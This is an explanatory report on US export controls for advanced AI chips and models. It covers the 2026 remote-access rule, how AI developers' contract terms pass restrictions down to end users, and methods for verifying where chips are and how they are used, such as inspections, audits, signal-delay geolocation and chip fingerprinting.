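Data centres that were already supplying "significant" computing power to restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027, and an operator must have the licence by then, not just have applied. The rule doesn't define "significant" for this purpose, but BIS presumably means more than 12 million TPP.

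An operator that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions". This threat matters most to a company that expects to buy more American chips. A company satisfied with the chips it has can probably keep using them for years, and BIS would need evidence and some help from the local government to stop it.

### Recommender systems

Chinese companies can rent unlimited computing power abroad for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products, services or content to users, such as shoes on a shopping site or the next clip in a video app. BIS thinks these systems don't pose the same threat to national security.

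The exemption covers only systems that do nothing else, so one that also writes product descriptions or makes videos wouldn't qualify. According to Katten, the supplier must report the customer's identity, the amount of computing power and the checks it carried out.

Chips used for other work during the day can train a language model at night. An operator that rents out whole machines may not see what its customer runs on them, so it would have to rely on the customer's word or find a way to check.

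The exemption's status is also uncertain for existing customers. The regulation exempts recommender systems, but Katten found that the rule's introduction lets operators who serve them continue for only 90 days before they need a licence. The regulation should prevail, since the introduction only explains it, but Katten advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

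### Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil

The licence requirement for these five countries applies however the data centre plans to use the chips. BIS will decide case by case and look at how well each country controls its own exports and cooperates with American investigators.

American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt, but their suppliers must report every month who took part in each transaction, who owns those companies, and the number, performance and destination of the chips. An American cloud company can therefore equip a site in Malaysia much more easily than a Malaysian competitor can. It still needs a licence if the site supplies more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

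The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a worse status under American export rules. This gives governments that want to keep their data centre industries a reason to police them.

### The separate rule for the UAE

Chip exports to the UAE have their own licence requirement, with an exception for approved companies. BIS probably needed a separate rule because it requires licences for chip exports to several groups of countries, and it had removed the UAE from one of those groups in July. Saudi Arabia and Qatar are still in that group, so their companies need licences even when a deal has settled how many chips BIS will approve.

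Approval removes only the licence requirement for the destination. The limit on serving restricted companies applies worldwide, so G42 would still need permission to rent 223 B300s to a Shanghai company.

### What the November rule does not govern

The rule doesn't apply to data centres in the United States. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s in Virginia isn't using exported chips, so the licence requirement doesn't arise, as National Law Review points out. Other rules may still forbid the rental, for example if the company is under sanctions.

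Ordinary use of a hosted model is also outside the rule in most cases. If an engineer in Beijing uses a chatbot that runs in the United States, no chip has left the country, and under BIS's older opinions on cloud software this generally isn't an export. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the November rule narrows that position without abandoning it. The rule comes closer to covering a chatbot that runs in Norway, but an ordinary customer uses far less than 12 million TPP. A provider that set aside 223 B300s to answer one Chinese company's questions would probably need a licence, since BIS wants to control running advanced models as well as training them.

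Customers from unrestricted countries can rent as much computing power as they like for their own purposes. An Indian or Brazilian company could use chips in a Norwegian data centre to train a model for cyberattacks without triggering this rule, provided it wasn't working for a restricted company or supplying models to one. BIS would have to rely on its older controls on military and weapons uses.

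## How do end-user agreements pass restrictions down to the final user?

End-user agreements pass restrictions down one contract at a time. Each seller must require its customer to accept the restrictions and impose them on the next customer. If one seller leaves them out, the buyers further down are not contractually bound by them, although export law may still apply.

### Three meanings of "end-user policy"

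"End-user policy" can mean the government's rules on who may receive an item, the promises a recipient makes to get it, or a company's terms of use. Suppose an American company sells servers and a language model to the transport ministry in Kenya. BIS's rules determine whether the ministry may have the servers. The ministry might sign a statement that it will use them only to manage traffic, and the model's developer might forbid customers to track people without their consent. If officials used the system to follow a journalist's car, they would violate the developer's terms and probably the ministry's signed statement, but the ministry might still be a lawful recipient under BIS's rules.

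Executive Order 14320 uses "end-user policies" to mean the government's rules. The order, as published in the Federal Register, requires packages to comply with "end-user policies, including chapter 58 of title 50, United States Code", and with BIS guidance. Chapter 58 contains the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law that authorizes the EAR. The order therefore seems to add no new rule about end users.

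In its April 2026 call for proposals, the International Trade Administration requires each consortium to describe its compliance programme and identify any end users, end uses or destinations that might raise export control problems. Applicants that don't know their end users yet can give preliminary information. The call doesn't include a template end-user agreement or require consortia to write one.

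### What a recipient signs for the government

For some licences, BIS requires a statement from the foreign buyer. The buyer and the final recipient use its standard form, BIS-711, to describe the end use and promise not to resell or re-export the items against the rules and to report any change of plan. For most licensed exports to China worth more than $50,000, the exporter instead needs a statement issued by China's commerce ministry.

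The licence then authorises only the items, end uses and parties in the application and any letters of explanation. BIS puts this condition on every licence, according to its *Standard License Condition FAQs*. BIS also says that a buyer can't resell or transfer the items unless the applicant asked for permission. A distributor in Nairobi that plans to sell servers on to three banks should therefore make sure the application covers those sales.

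BIS regulations require the exporter to send the licence conditions in writing to everyone they apply to. Some licences also require a signed acknowledgement. The signature can help prosecutors, who have to prove that a defendant broke the rules wilfully, because a company that signed for the conditions can hardly claim it didn't know about them.

If the application contains a false statement, the licence counts as void from the day BIS issued it. An exporter that unknowingly repeated a buyer's false statement could therefore have shipped without a licence.

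Licence conditions can also end early. If an item stops needing a licence, the conditions no longer bind the exporter or the foreign recipient. When BIS exempted approved Emirati companies from chip licences in July 2026, it probably also released G42 from conditions on chips it had already received under licence. Any promises G42 made separately, or that came with the new exemption, would still apply.

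### The usual clauses

A company can use its own contract to forbid things that export law allows. If an American developer puts a copy of an unpublished model on servers belonging to an insurance company in Nairobi, their contract would probably include most of these clauses.

| Clause | What it gives the developer | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted users and places | A clear breach if anyone else gets access | "Affiliates" may include companies that nobody has checked |
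| Forbidden uses | Grounds to object to harmful uses that are legal | The parties may disagree about words such as "surveillance" |
| No re-export or resale | A say over the next recipient | It may cover copies of the model but not remote access |
| Security duties | Specific measures, such as encryption | "Reasonable care" leaves the choice to the customer |
| Record keeping | Evidence of who used the model | The customer writes the records |
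| Audit rights | Permission to inspect the site | Local law or a long notice period may get in the way |
| Notice of incidents | A chance to change keys or passwords | The deadline may start only when the customer notices the incident |
| Suspension | A quick stop to a hosted service | It doesn't stop a copy that runs by itself |
| Termination | An end to the right to use the model | The customer may secretly keep a copy |
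| Damages | Compensation | The contract usually caps the amount |
| Governing law | A known set of rules and a known place for disputes | A winning party may still need a foreign court to collect |

Hosted services need fewer of these clauses because the developer keeps the model and can refuse to run it. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* requires customers to answer reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify who they are and how they use the service, but contains no right to inspect their premises. Customers must also report a compromised account.

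Anthropic can suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably believes the customer, or one of the customer's users, is breaking its usage rules. Anthropic must give 30 days' notice before terminating a customer for a breach, and the customer can avoid termination by fixing the problem in that time. If the law forbids the service, Anthropic can terminate immediately.

Damages are a much weaker remedy. Each side's liability is capped at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and neither can claim lost profits. If a customer paid $50,000 in that period and used the model's answers to train a competing model, Anthropic could normally claim no more than $50,000, however much business it lost to the new model. A court might ignore the cap in a case of fraud.

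The liability cap doesn't apply when an outsider sues Anthropic over a customer's forbidden use. If criminals used a customer's app to break into a bank, and the bank sued Anthropic, the customer would generally have to defend the case and pay any judgment. This gives a business that serves thousands of strangers a good reason to check how they use its app.

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement for business customers, replaced in January 2026, let the company claim indirect losses, such as lost profits, if a customer broke the restrictions on use. The total was still capped at 12 months' payments, except in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so the cap would probably not have protected a customer who deliberately used a model's answers to copy it.

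Anthropic sends disputes with European customers to an arbitrator in Dublin, under Irish law, and nearly all others to San Francisco, under Californian law. Arbitration suits international contracts because more than 170 countries have joined a treaty on enforcing foreign arbitration awards. Enforcing an award against a foreign ministry can be harder, since government property is often immune from seizure. A developer that sells to a ministry should ask it to waive that immunity in the contract.

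### Answering for somebody else's users

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers anyone who submits a request to the company's models, including people who reach them through a cloud provider, a reseller or another company's app. *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, dates the current version to 12 November 2026. That version forbids, among other things, weapons development, tracking people without consent, and using the models' answers to train other models without permission.

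A person doesn't become a party to a contract just because it mentions them, so Anthropic also makes its direct customers responsible for all activity under their accounts. Customers may build products for their own users, but may not resell the service without approval or give anyone access from a region Anthropic doesn't support.

OpenAI's 2025 agreement required customers to promise that they would not break its rules and "will not permit" their end users to break them. If an end user broke the agreement, OpenAI could ask the customer to close that person's account, and could close it itself if the customer didn't. For a hospital with 2,000 staff, this is better than losing the whole service because of one person. OpenAI could still suspend the customer if the customer broke the rules.

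ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* quotes the August 2026 version of the terms, which makes the customer "solely responsible" for ensuring that its use complies with sanctions and export control laws. This assigns responsibility to the customer as between the two companies, but a contract can't remove duties that the law places on OpenAI.

Amazon's standard cloud agreement goes further. It requires customers to make sure their end users meet the same obligations, keep their contracts with those users consistent with Amazon's, and immediately suspend any user they find breaking the rules. A clause that makes a customer put restrictions into its own contracts is called a "flow-down" clause.

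A good flow-down clause also requires evidence. OpenAI's *Professional Services Security Measures* requires subcontractors to check the staff they assign against American sanctions and export control lists, keep proof of the checks, and hand it over on request. OpenAI therefore doesn't have to wait for something to go wrong to find out whether a subcontractor did the checks. A reseller could accept the same duties for its customers, although it would probably resist showing a supplier its customer list.

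### Companies owned from unsupported regions

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies controlled from places where it doesn't offer its products, such as China. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) covers any company, wherever it is located, that is more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places.

Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data or help the intelligence services, regardless of where they operate or what their employees want. It also worried that subsidiaries would distil its models. The change also applied to customers of other companies' clouds, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*.

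BIS has extended the suspension of its Affiliates Rule to 10 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*. The rule would restrict companies at least half owned by firms on the Entity List. The two tests give different results for a company in Singapore.

| Owners of the Singaporean company | Anthropic's rule | BIS's rule, if it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| An unlisted Shanghai software firm owns all of it | Barred | Not restricted |
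| A listed Shanghai firm owns exactly half | Barred only if China has control | Restricted |
| Two listed Shanghai firms own 30 and 20 percent | Barred only if China has control | Restricted, because BIS adds the stakes together |
| Two unlisted founders in Shanghai own all of it | Probably barred, as under Chinese control | Not restricted |

Anthropic's rule matters most in the first case, because American export law would generally let the Singaporean company use Claude and only Anthropic's terms stop it. Anthropic could also change or drop the rule at any time without asking the government.

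Some lawyers advise exporters to put BIS's ownership test into their contracts before it takes effect. Mondaq's *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* recommends adding it to general terms and end-user certificates. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) gives similar advice and notes that the suspension is part of a trade truce with China. An exporter that already had the clause wouldn't have to renegotiate its contracts if the truce failed.

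Such a clause should also require the customer to report changes in ownership. A Kenyan family might own all of a company when the company signs, then sell 60 percent of it to a Chinese firm the next spring. Unless the contract requires the customer to report the sale or the supplier checks again, the supplier may keep relying on an answer that is no longer true.

### Special terms for governments

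Governments often want to do things that ordinary terms forbid. Anthropic may set different restrictions for some government customers if it thinks the restrictions and safeguards are good enough to prevent harm. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) gives the example of allowing carefully selected agencies to analyse foreign intelligence. The bans on disinformation, weapons design, censorship, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations still apply.

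Anthropic considers an agency's legal powers, its safeguards, its willingness to keep talking to the company, and how much independent and democratic oversight it has. When the company published this page in March 2026, the exception covered only models at "AI Safety Level 2", not those that needed the stronger ASL-3 protections. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic had supplied custom models to American national security customers.

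A powerful customer may refuse to accept these restrictions. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026) records that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026, after the company refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic has challenged the designation in court. A foreign defence ministry would have less power over an American company, but it could refuse to buy anything unless such terms were removed.

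In its terms for American agencies that buy through the reseller Carahsoft, Anthropic limits an agency's duties under the data processing agreement to federal law but keeps its usage policy and regional restrictions. A reseller abroad could adapt terms for governments in the same way, using local law in some clauses and leaving the developer's restrictions unchanged.

### Open-weight licences

Developers that publish their weights can attach conditions too. Meta's licence for Llama 4, a family of models released in April 2025, requires users to obey trade laws and follow a policy that bans military use, among other things. Anyone who redistributes the model must include a copy of the licence. If a user breaks the terms, Meta can end the licence, and the user must then delete the model.

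Meta's Llama 4 licence also gives no rights to people living in the European Union or companies based there, but it lets them use products that others have built with the model. A German hospital could therefore use an American company's service based on Llama 4, but it couldn't legally run its own copy of the model under this licence.

OpenAI put far fewer conditions on the two open models it released in August 2025. It released them under Apache 2.0, a common software licence that doesn't restrict who may use a product or for what purpose. Anyone who passes the models on must include the licence and certain notices. OpenAI also added a short usage policy that mainly asks users to obey the law.

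| | Final users | Restricted places and owners | Passing it on | Limit on the customer's liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's commercial terms | Customer answers for them | Unsupported regions, and companies under their control | Resale only with approval | 12 months' fees, except for outsiders' claims |
| OpenAI's 2025 business agreement | Customer must not permit breaches | Set by OpenAI's policies and the law | No resale of account access | 12 months' payments, with exceptions |
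| Amazon's cloud agreement | Customer must use consistent terms and suspend violators | Set by trade law, plus any limits from the model's developer | Resale only with approval | 12 months' fees, with exceptions |
| Meta's Llama 4 licence | Redistributors must pass on the licence | No rights to run the model in the EU | Allowed, with the licence | None |

Meta would have to find a user before it could enforce its licence, which looks the strictest in the last column. Meta has no account to suspend, and a copy of the model keeps working after the licence ends. Someone who gets the file from a friend may never have agreed to the licence.

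Copyright could help Meta here, because it applies even to people who haven't signed anything. But it is unclear whether model weights qualify for copyright, since an algorithm sets the numbers. Trade secret law can also apply to people who never signed a contract, but it doesn't protect a file that the developer has published.

### From the developer to a building site in Mombasa

Suppose an American developer has the same ownership rule as Anthropic and sells access to its model through an American cloud. A software company in Nairobi uses the model in an app that drafts building contracts. A reseller in Mombasa sells subscriptions to the app, with the developer's approval. One of the reseller's customers is a construction company 70 percent owned by a Shanghai firm, so the developer's rule bars it.

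The restriction would have to pass through each of these contracts:

1. The cloud company agrees with the developer on where it may sell the model.
2. The software company in Nairobi accepts the developer's terms before it can use the model. The ownership rule now binds it.
3. The reseller signs a contract with the software company. This contract must state the ownership rule and make the reseller put it into its own contracts.
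4. The construction company signs up with the reseller. The form must ask who owns it and forbid use by companies that the rule bars.

Model developers sometimes contract directly with a cloud company's customers, which means they don't have to rely on the cloud company to pass on their rules. Anthropic's terms for Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, are an agreement between Anthropic and the customer (Anthropic, 2024). Its terms for Google's cloud also restrict customers and their users to supported countries (Anthropic, 2024).

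The restrictions are most likely to be lost in Kenya. The software company might use a standard contract that requires the reseller to "comply with all applicable laws". That would pass on American sanctions but not the ownership rule, because no law requires it. The reseller would then have no reason to ask the construction company about its owners.

If the reseller doesn't ask the construction company to promise to follow the rule, the construction company can use the app without breaking any promise. The developer can't sue it for breach of contract, because they have no contract. The developer can ask the software company to close the account, or suspend the software company, which would also cut off all its other customers. It can also claim damages from the software company, which may then have to bear the loss because it never passed the rule on to the reseller.

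If the reseller does ask and the construction company lies, the construction company breaches only its contract with the reseller. The reseller might not want to enforce a rule written in California if that means losing 50 subscriptions. The developer could require the reseller's contracts to let the developer enforce the restriction directly. English and American law both allow two parties to give a third party that right. Or the app could show every new customer the developer's terms and require them to accept before logging in.

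Governments can require flow-down clauses by law. Since March 2024, the European Union has required exporters of certain goods, including many processors, to prohibit re-export to Russia in their contracts with most foreign buyers. The contracts must also include adequate remedies for a breach. Under the European Commission's model clause, the buyer must do its best to stop resellers from defeating the ban, and must monitor them. The United States could require similar clauses from consortia in its exports programme, which already get government help with their sales.

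### When the state can punish a breach

An American licence condition can apply even when the chain of contracts is broken. The U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties* makes it unlawful for anyone to violate a licence, cause a violation or help with one. It also bars anyone from buying, using, storing or selling an exported item if they know that a violation has happened or is about to happen in connection with it.

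Suppose BIS licensed a shipment of servers to the Nairobi software company for its own use, and the company sold them to the builders in Mombasa. The software company would have broken the licence. If the builders knew that, they would have broken American law too, even if their contract never mentioned export controls.

| | Breach of contract | Breach of a licence condition |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be liable | Whoever agreed to the contract | Anyone who breaks the condition, causes the breach or helps with it |
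| Who can act | The other party, or someone the contract allows to enforce it | BIS, or federal prosecutors |
| Does intent matter? | Usually not | Usually not for civil penalties, but crimes must be wilful |
| Main consequences | Suspension, termination, damages | Fines, prison, loss of the right to export |

The maximum civil penalty is $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For servers worth $40 million, the maximum would be $80 million. The $300,000 figure generally rises each year with inflation, according to the University of Rochester's *Violations / Penalties*. A criminal conviction can bring a fine of up to $1 million, forfeiture of property connected with the crime and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

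Lying in an end-user statement can also be an offence, even if the lie reaches the American government only through somebody else. The construction company could therefore be liable for a lie that the exporter innocently copied into a licence application. Anyone who has made a statement to the Commerce Department about a licence must report important changes in writing, whereas a private contract requires this only if the parties include such a term.

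An exporter can also put the licence conditions into its contract. If the software company then resold the servers, the exporter could stop supplying it without waiting for BIS to investigate. BIS could punish the resale, but it couldn't enforce the exporter's other terms, such as a ban on using the servers to track people, unless they were also licence conditions.

Usually only the contract will protect the model itself, because exporting it rarely requires a licence whose conditions the customer could break. If the Nairobi company got its own copy of the model and gave it to an ordinary builder with Chinese owners, it might owe the developer damages, but it probably would not have broken American law. If it knowingly gave the copy to a company on the Entity List, BIS could act even if the contract did not cover re-export.

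## How can an exporter tell whether the terms are being kept?

An exporter that hosts its model can check the logs, although it may have promised its customers not to read much of them. Once the buyer has the machines, the exporter depends on inspectors, auditors and signals from the chips. These can show where the hardware is and sometimes what software it runs, but rarely what it is used for.

### Visits by American officials

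BIS sends officials to check foreign buyers in person. The Commerce Department's inspector general describes two kinds of "end-use check". A pre-licence check, done before BIS approves a sale, can reveal that the buyer is a shell company, and a post-shipment verification can reveal that the goods are missing.

American inspectors have no power to search a building in Malaysia, so they need permission from the site's owner and, in practice, from the host government. If they can't complete a check, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes further exports to it harder.

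BIS officers carried out just over 1,400 checks in 60 countries in fiscal year 2024, according to an amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026). Those checks covered all kinds of dual-use goods. BIS processed more than 45,000 licence applications that year, so it made about three checks for every 100 applications.

According to the amendment, there were 11 export control officers abroad in 2025. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, the head of BIS, Kessler (2026), puts the number of enforcement officials overseas at 25, which may include other jobs or recent hires. He asked Congress for enough money to have 65. His enforcement chief, Peters (2026), told Congress that violators exploit the bureau's small numbers by diverting more goods through more complicated networks. Both men were asking for money, but the bureau's critics also describe it as stretched. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in a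 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that the Commerce Department has lost about a fifth of its staff. GAO found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and hadn't done any bureau-wide planning since 2016.

The number of chips is growing much faster than the number of officials. Qatar's deal alone allows 300,000 chips by the end of 2028, enough to fill more than 4,000 racks of 72. The U.S. Department of Commerce has promised that BIS will monitor compliance there "on an ongoing basis". Officials may be able to monitor a few huge sites in the Gulf, but smaller data centres scattered across Southeast Asia are harder to check because each visit covers fewer chips.

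### Counting a sample

An inspector doesn't need to count every chip. If a share *d* of the chips on the list is missing and the inspector picks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ.

If a tenth of the chips are missing, an inspector who checks 30 at random has about a 96 percent chance of discovering that at least one is gone. The inspector needs to check about 300 for a 95 percent chance if only one in a hundred is missing. The size of the site hardly matters, so 300 is enough whether the site should hold 5,000 chips or 100,000.

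An inspection works only if the inspector knows which chips should be there. BIS knows the quantities from licences and export filings, but its ordinary record-keeping rules don't require an inventory of each site, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out. BIS required inventories and half-yearly reports from data centres in its validated end-user scheme. It abolished that scheme for data centres in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight.

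The inspector also has to tell real chips from fakes. In 2026 prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle servers to China. According to the indictment, participants showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers, and one of the defendants posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the identity of everyone present, looking for tampered stickers and testing that the machines work. A stronger test is to switch on a chip and have it sign a message with its built-in key.

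Even a perfect count misses remote use, because rented chips stay in place.

### Cameras and recalled chips

Inspectors can save travel costs by checking a site over video, using fixed cameras or directing an employee who carries a camera through the building. The operator may stage the scene or replace the feed with AI-generated video, so inspectors should make unpredictable requests, such as asking staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack.

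BIS could also demand that an owner send particular chips to the nearest American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. A chip that has gone to China would be hard to bring back in time. The same sampling formula applies, so BIS could learn a lot from a few dozen recalls. Avellar and Grunewald argue that this wouldn't burden data centres much, because they already replace faulty chips. One American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45 percent of its 1,056 chips a year. But BIS would need a register of who owns which chip, and embassies would need secure storage and staff who can spot a fake.

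Like ordinary visits, both methods cover only the places and chips that BIS knows about. Nuclear inspections in Iraq had the same weakness before 1991, when the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on facilities that the government had declared and missed a secret weapons programme.

### Audits and certificates

Private auditors could do much of this work, but BIS has no system for accrediting them. An exporter can still hire one if its contract with the buyer includes an audit clause. The auditor might trace a sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records, or test whether a data centre checks its customers. Forged papers can defeat the first kind of audit, and a convincing front company can defeat the second.

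An auditor can also work out how much computing a data centre has supplied to each customer. The total number of operations is

peak operations per second × share of the peak actually used × seconds of use × number of chips.

A customer that runs 700 H100s for 30 days at 40 percent of their peak speed performs about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations. The operator's allocation logs show how many chips the customer had and for how long, and the bills provide a cross-check. If the operator can't measure what percentage of peak speed the chips reached, the auditor has to assume one. Assuming 40 percent when the true figure is 60 would miss a third of the operations.

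Avellar and Grunewald proposed these audits before BIS regulated remote access. Now that it does, auditors can use the same logs to check whether a data centre has supplied more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. A customer could still divide its work among several providers, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share warnings, as banks do about fraud. Auditors also couldn't tell from the logs whether a supposed recommender system was really something else.

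Security audits can give an exporter some confidence that the operator reviews its logs and removes former employees' access. For an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, an auditor examines how an organisation manages information security. For a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an accountant tests whether certain controls worked over a period, usually several months. But the operator helps choose what either audit covers, and might leave out the servers that hold the model. Neither audit is designed to establish whether the operator's customers are lawful or whether the chips are still on site.

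### Misuse detection by the host

A provider that hosts the model can see the customer's account and payment details, the time and network address of each request, and normally the request and answer themselves. It can also run classifiers, which are programs that score each exchange for signs of forbidden use. The customer doesn't have to cooperate, but one that sells an app to others can help by attaching a scrambled identifier for each of its users. The provider can then link one person's requests without learning that person's name.

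Rare misuse is hard to detect without many false alarms. A provider might handle 10 million requests a day, of which 100 break its terms. A classifier that catches 95 percent of the bad requests and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others would produce 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If each alarm took two minutes to review, the provider would need more than 40 full-time reviewers. A slower second classifier could filter the alarms before staff see them. If it kept 95 percent of the correct alarms and 1 percent of the false ones, staff would have about 90 real cases and 100 false alarms to review each day.

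A single request often reveals little. As with distillation, the evidence may be a pattern across thousands of accounts. To find such patterns, the provider has to keep records for a while, which many customers don't want.

### Privacy promises

Providers usually promise business customers not to train models on their data and to delete requests and answers after a set time. In 2025 OpenAI's standard limit for customers who built software on its models was 30 days. It also offered approved customers "zero data retention", which kept their content out of its abuse-monitoring logs. Microsoft let approved customers of its Azure OpenAI service opt out of staff review of flagged requests.

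These promises matter to a foreign hospital or bank, which may be legally required to keep records secret, but they also limit what a provider can investigate. A classifier can still check and block requests as they arrive, but if a pattern emerges a month later, the provider can't go back and read what the customer asked. The customers with the best reasons for secrecy, such as defence ministries, may also be the ones whose misuse would do the most harm.

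Confidential computing can enforce the promise with a technical barrier. Under NVIDIA's design for customers' premises, the developer can monitor only what the customer chooses to share.

### Attestation

If the operator lets a machine send its attestation reports, the exporter can detect when someone has replaced the approved program, for example with a version without the misuse filter.

The reports don't show whom an unaltered program is serving, and a host that attacks the hardware may be able to forge them.

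### Measuring distance by delay

Exporters can also use a chip's signing key to check where it is. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the landmark times the exchange. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds in each direction, so the chip is within

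5 × 200 = 1,000 kilometres.

The chip is probably much closer than the maximum distance calculated from its response time, because it needs some of that time to sign the response. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that indirect routes and busy networks also add delay. A cautious exporter might still use a limit of 1,500 kilometres, because radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, faster than signals in cables.

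For a data centre in Malaysia, either limit would be enough to rule out China. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip that responds to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be there. Ruling out China is harder for a data centre in Hanoi, which is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border. The chip would have to respond to a landmark in the city within 1.4 milliseconds. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want dense networks of landmarks near the places where diversion is most likely. Several landmarks can also narrow down the location, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

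A slow response is only a reason for the exporter to look further, since the owner may have delayed it deliberately or the network may have been busy. An owner with a private high-speed cable might fool a system that assumes ordinary internet speeds, and someone who controlled a landmark could report false times. A chip that is in a crate or switched off doesn't respond at all.

Avellar and Grunewald nevertheless rate the method's effectiveness as "high", which they define as difficult to evade even for well-resourced, state-linked buyers. They base the rating on their own judgement rather than tests, and it seems generous given the ways to evade the method that they list. The method is cheap, though. They estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the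 same earlier study for a total below $1 million over several years. Even the higher figure is small compared with sales of tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips to Qatar.

### Fingerprinting the chip

The most serious attack on location checks is to steal the chip's cryptographic key. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), another chip could then pose as the original. For example, a decoy in Malaysia could respond to the landmark server that checks location while the real chip ran in China.

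Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tried to identify chips without a key, using the tiny differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model. Their program makes parts of a chip compete to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed differs from chip to chip. The landmark sends a new starting number each time so that the owner can't replay an old answer.

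Researchers tested 24 Nvidia H200 chips with two starting numbers and ten runs for each. The program matched a single new run to the right chip 98.8 percent of the time. It made no mistakes when they used the better of two runs, though the true accuracy could still have been as low as 98.5 percent. The researchers haven't shown that a chip's fingerprint stays the same after the chip moves or heats up, or that fingerprints differ enough to tell hundreds of thousands of chips apart.

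Timing may be a bigger problem. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, so an owner who could run the program 1 percent faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 kilometres. Tee and Happel recognise that the method is secure only if nobody can speed up the program or simulate the chip, and they leave that question to further research.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that can report where its chips are. In December 2025, the company announced it as an optional tool for keeping data centres running smoothly, and stressed that its chips had no hardware tracking or kill switches. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, at "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin,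 2026). Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

The operator installs a small program on each server that sends Nvidia data on the chips' power use, temperature, workload and faults. According to Nvidia, the program collects only data about the machines and can't change their settings. On the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, it also checks each day that nobody has tampered with a chip's configuration. The older H100 and H200, which make up many existing clusters, can send the other data but don't get this check.

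Nvidia's location technology estimates where chips are from communication delays between them and its servers, according to Avellar and Grunewald. The operator installs the program, so a smuggler can choose not to install it. Nvidia would then have to notice that a customer had bought 1,000 chips and only 900 were reporting, and find out whether the other 100 were in China or in a storeroom. Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 chips at the time of the announcement. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia hasn't disclosed a penalty for neoclouds that don't comply.

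### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to making some kind of check compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. A House committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress hasn't yet passed this defence bill, though it has passed one every year for decades.

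In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, recalls Nvidia's staff telling him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't respond to the claim, but its November announcement makes the association's objection hard to defend.

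The Act may not lead to tracking by signal delay. The committee's version lets the department choose among several mechanisms, including periodic on-site audits, and gives it up to a year to impose one. It doesn't force companies to track locations or build in a remote off switch, and the department can waive some requirements if they would harm American competitiveness. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice. The criticism is fair, because an operator that knew the audit date could borrow chips from another site for the day.

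### From a hosted model to an isolated network

How much an exporter can check depends mainly on who runs the model and whether the machines are connected to the outside world.

| Form of export | Users and requests | Software | Location of the chips | What the exporter is most likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model hosted at home | Visible, within privacy promises | Exporter controls it | Known | False identities, and misuse that looks like ordinary work |
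| Model run by the exporter in the buyer's country | Visible, within the contract and local law | Exporter controls it | Known, if its staff can visit | Interference by the host |
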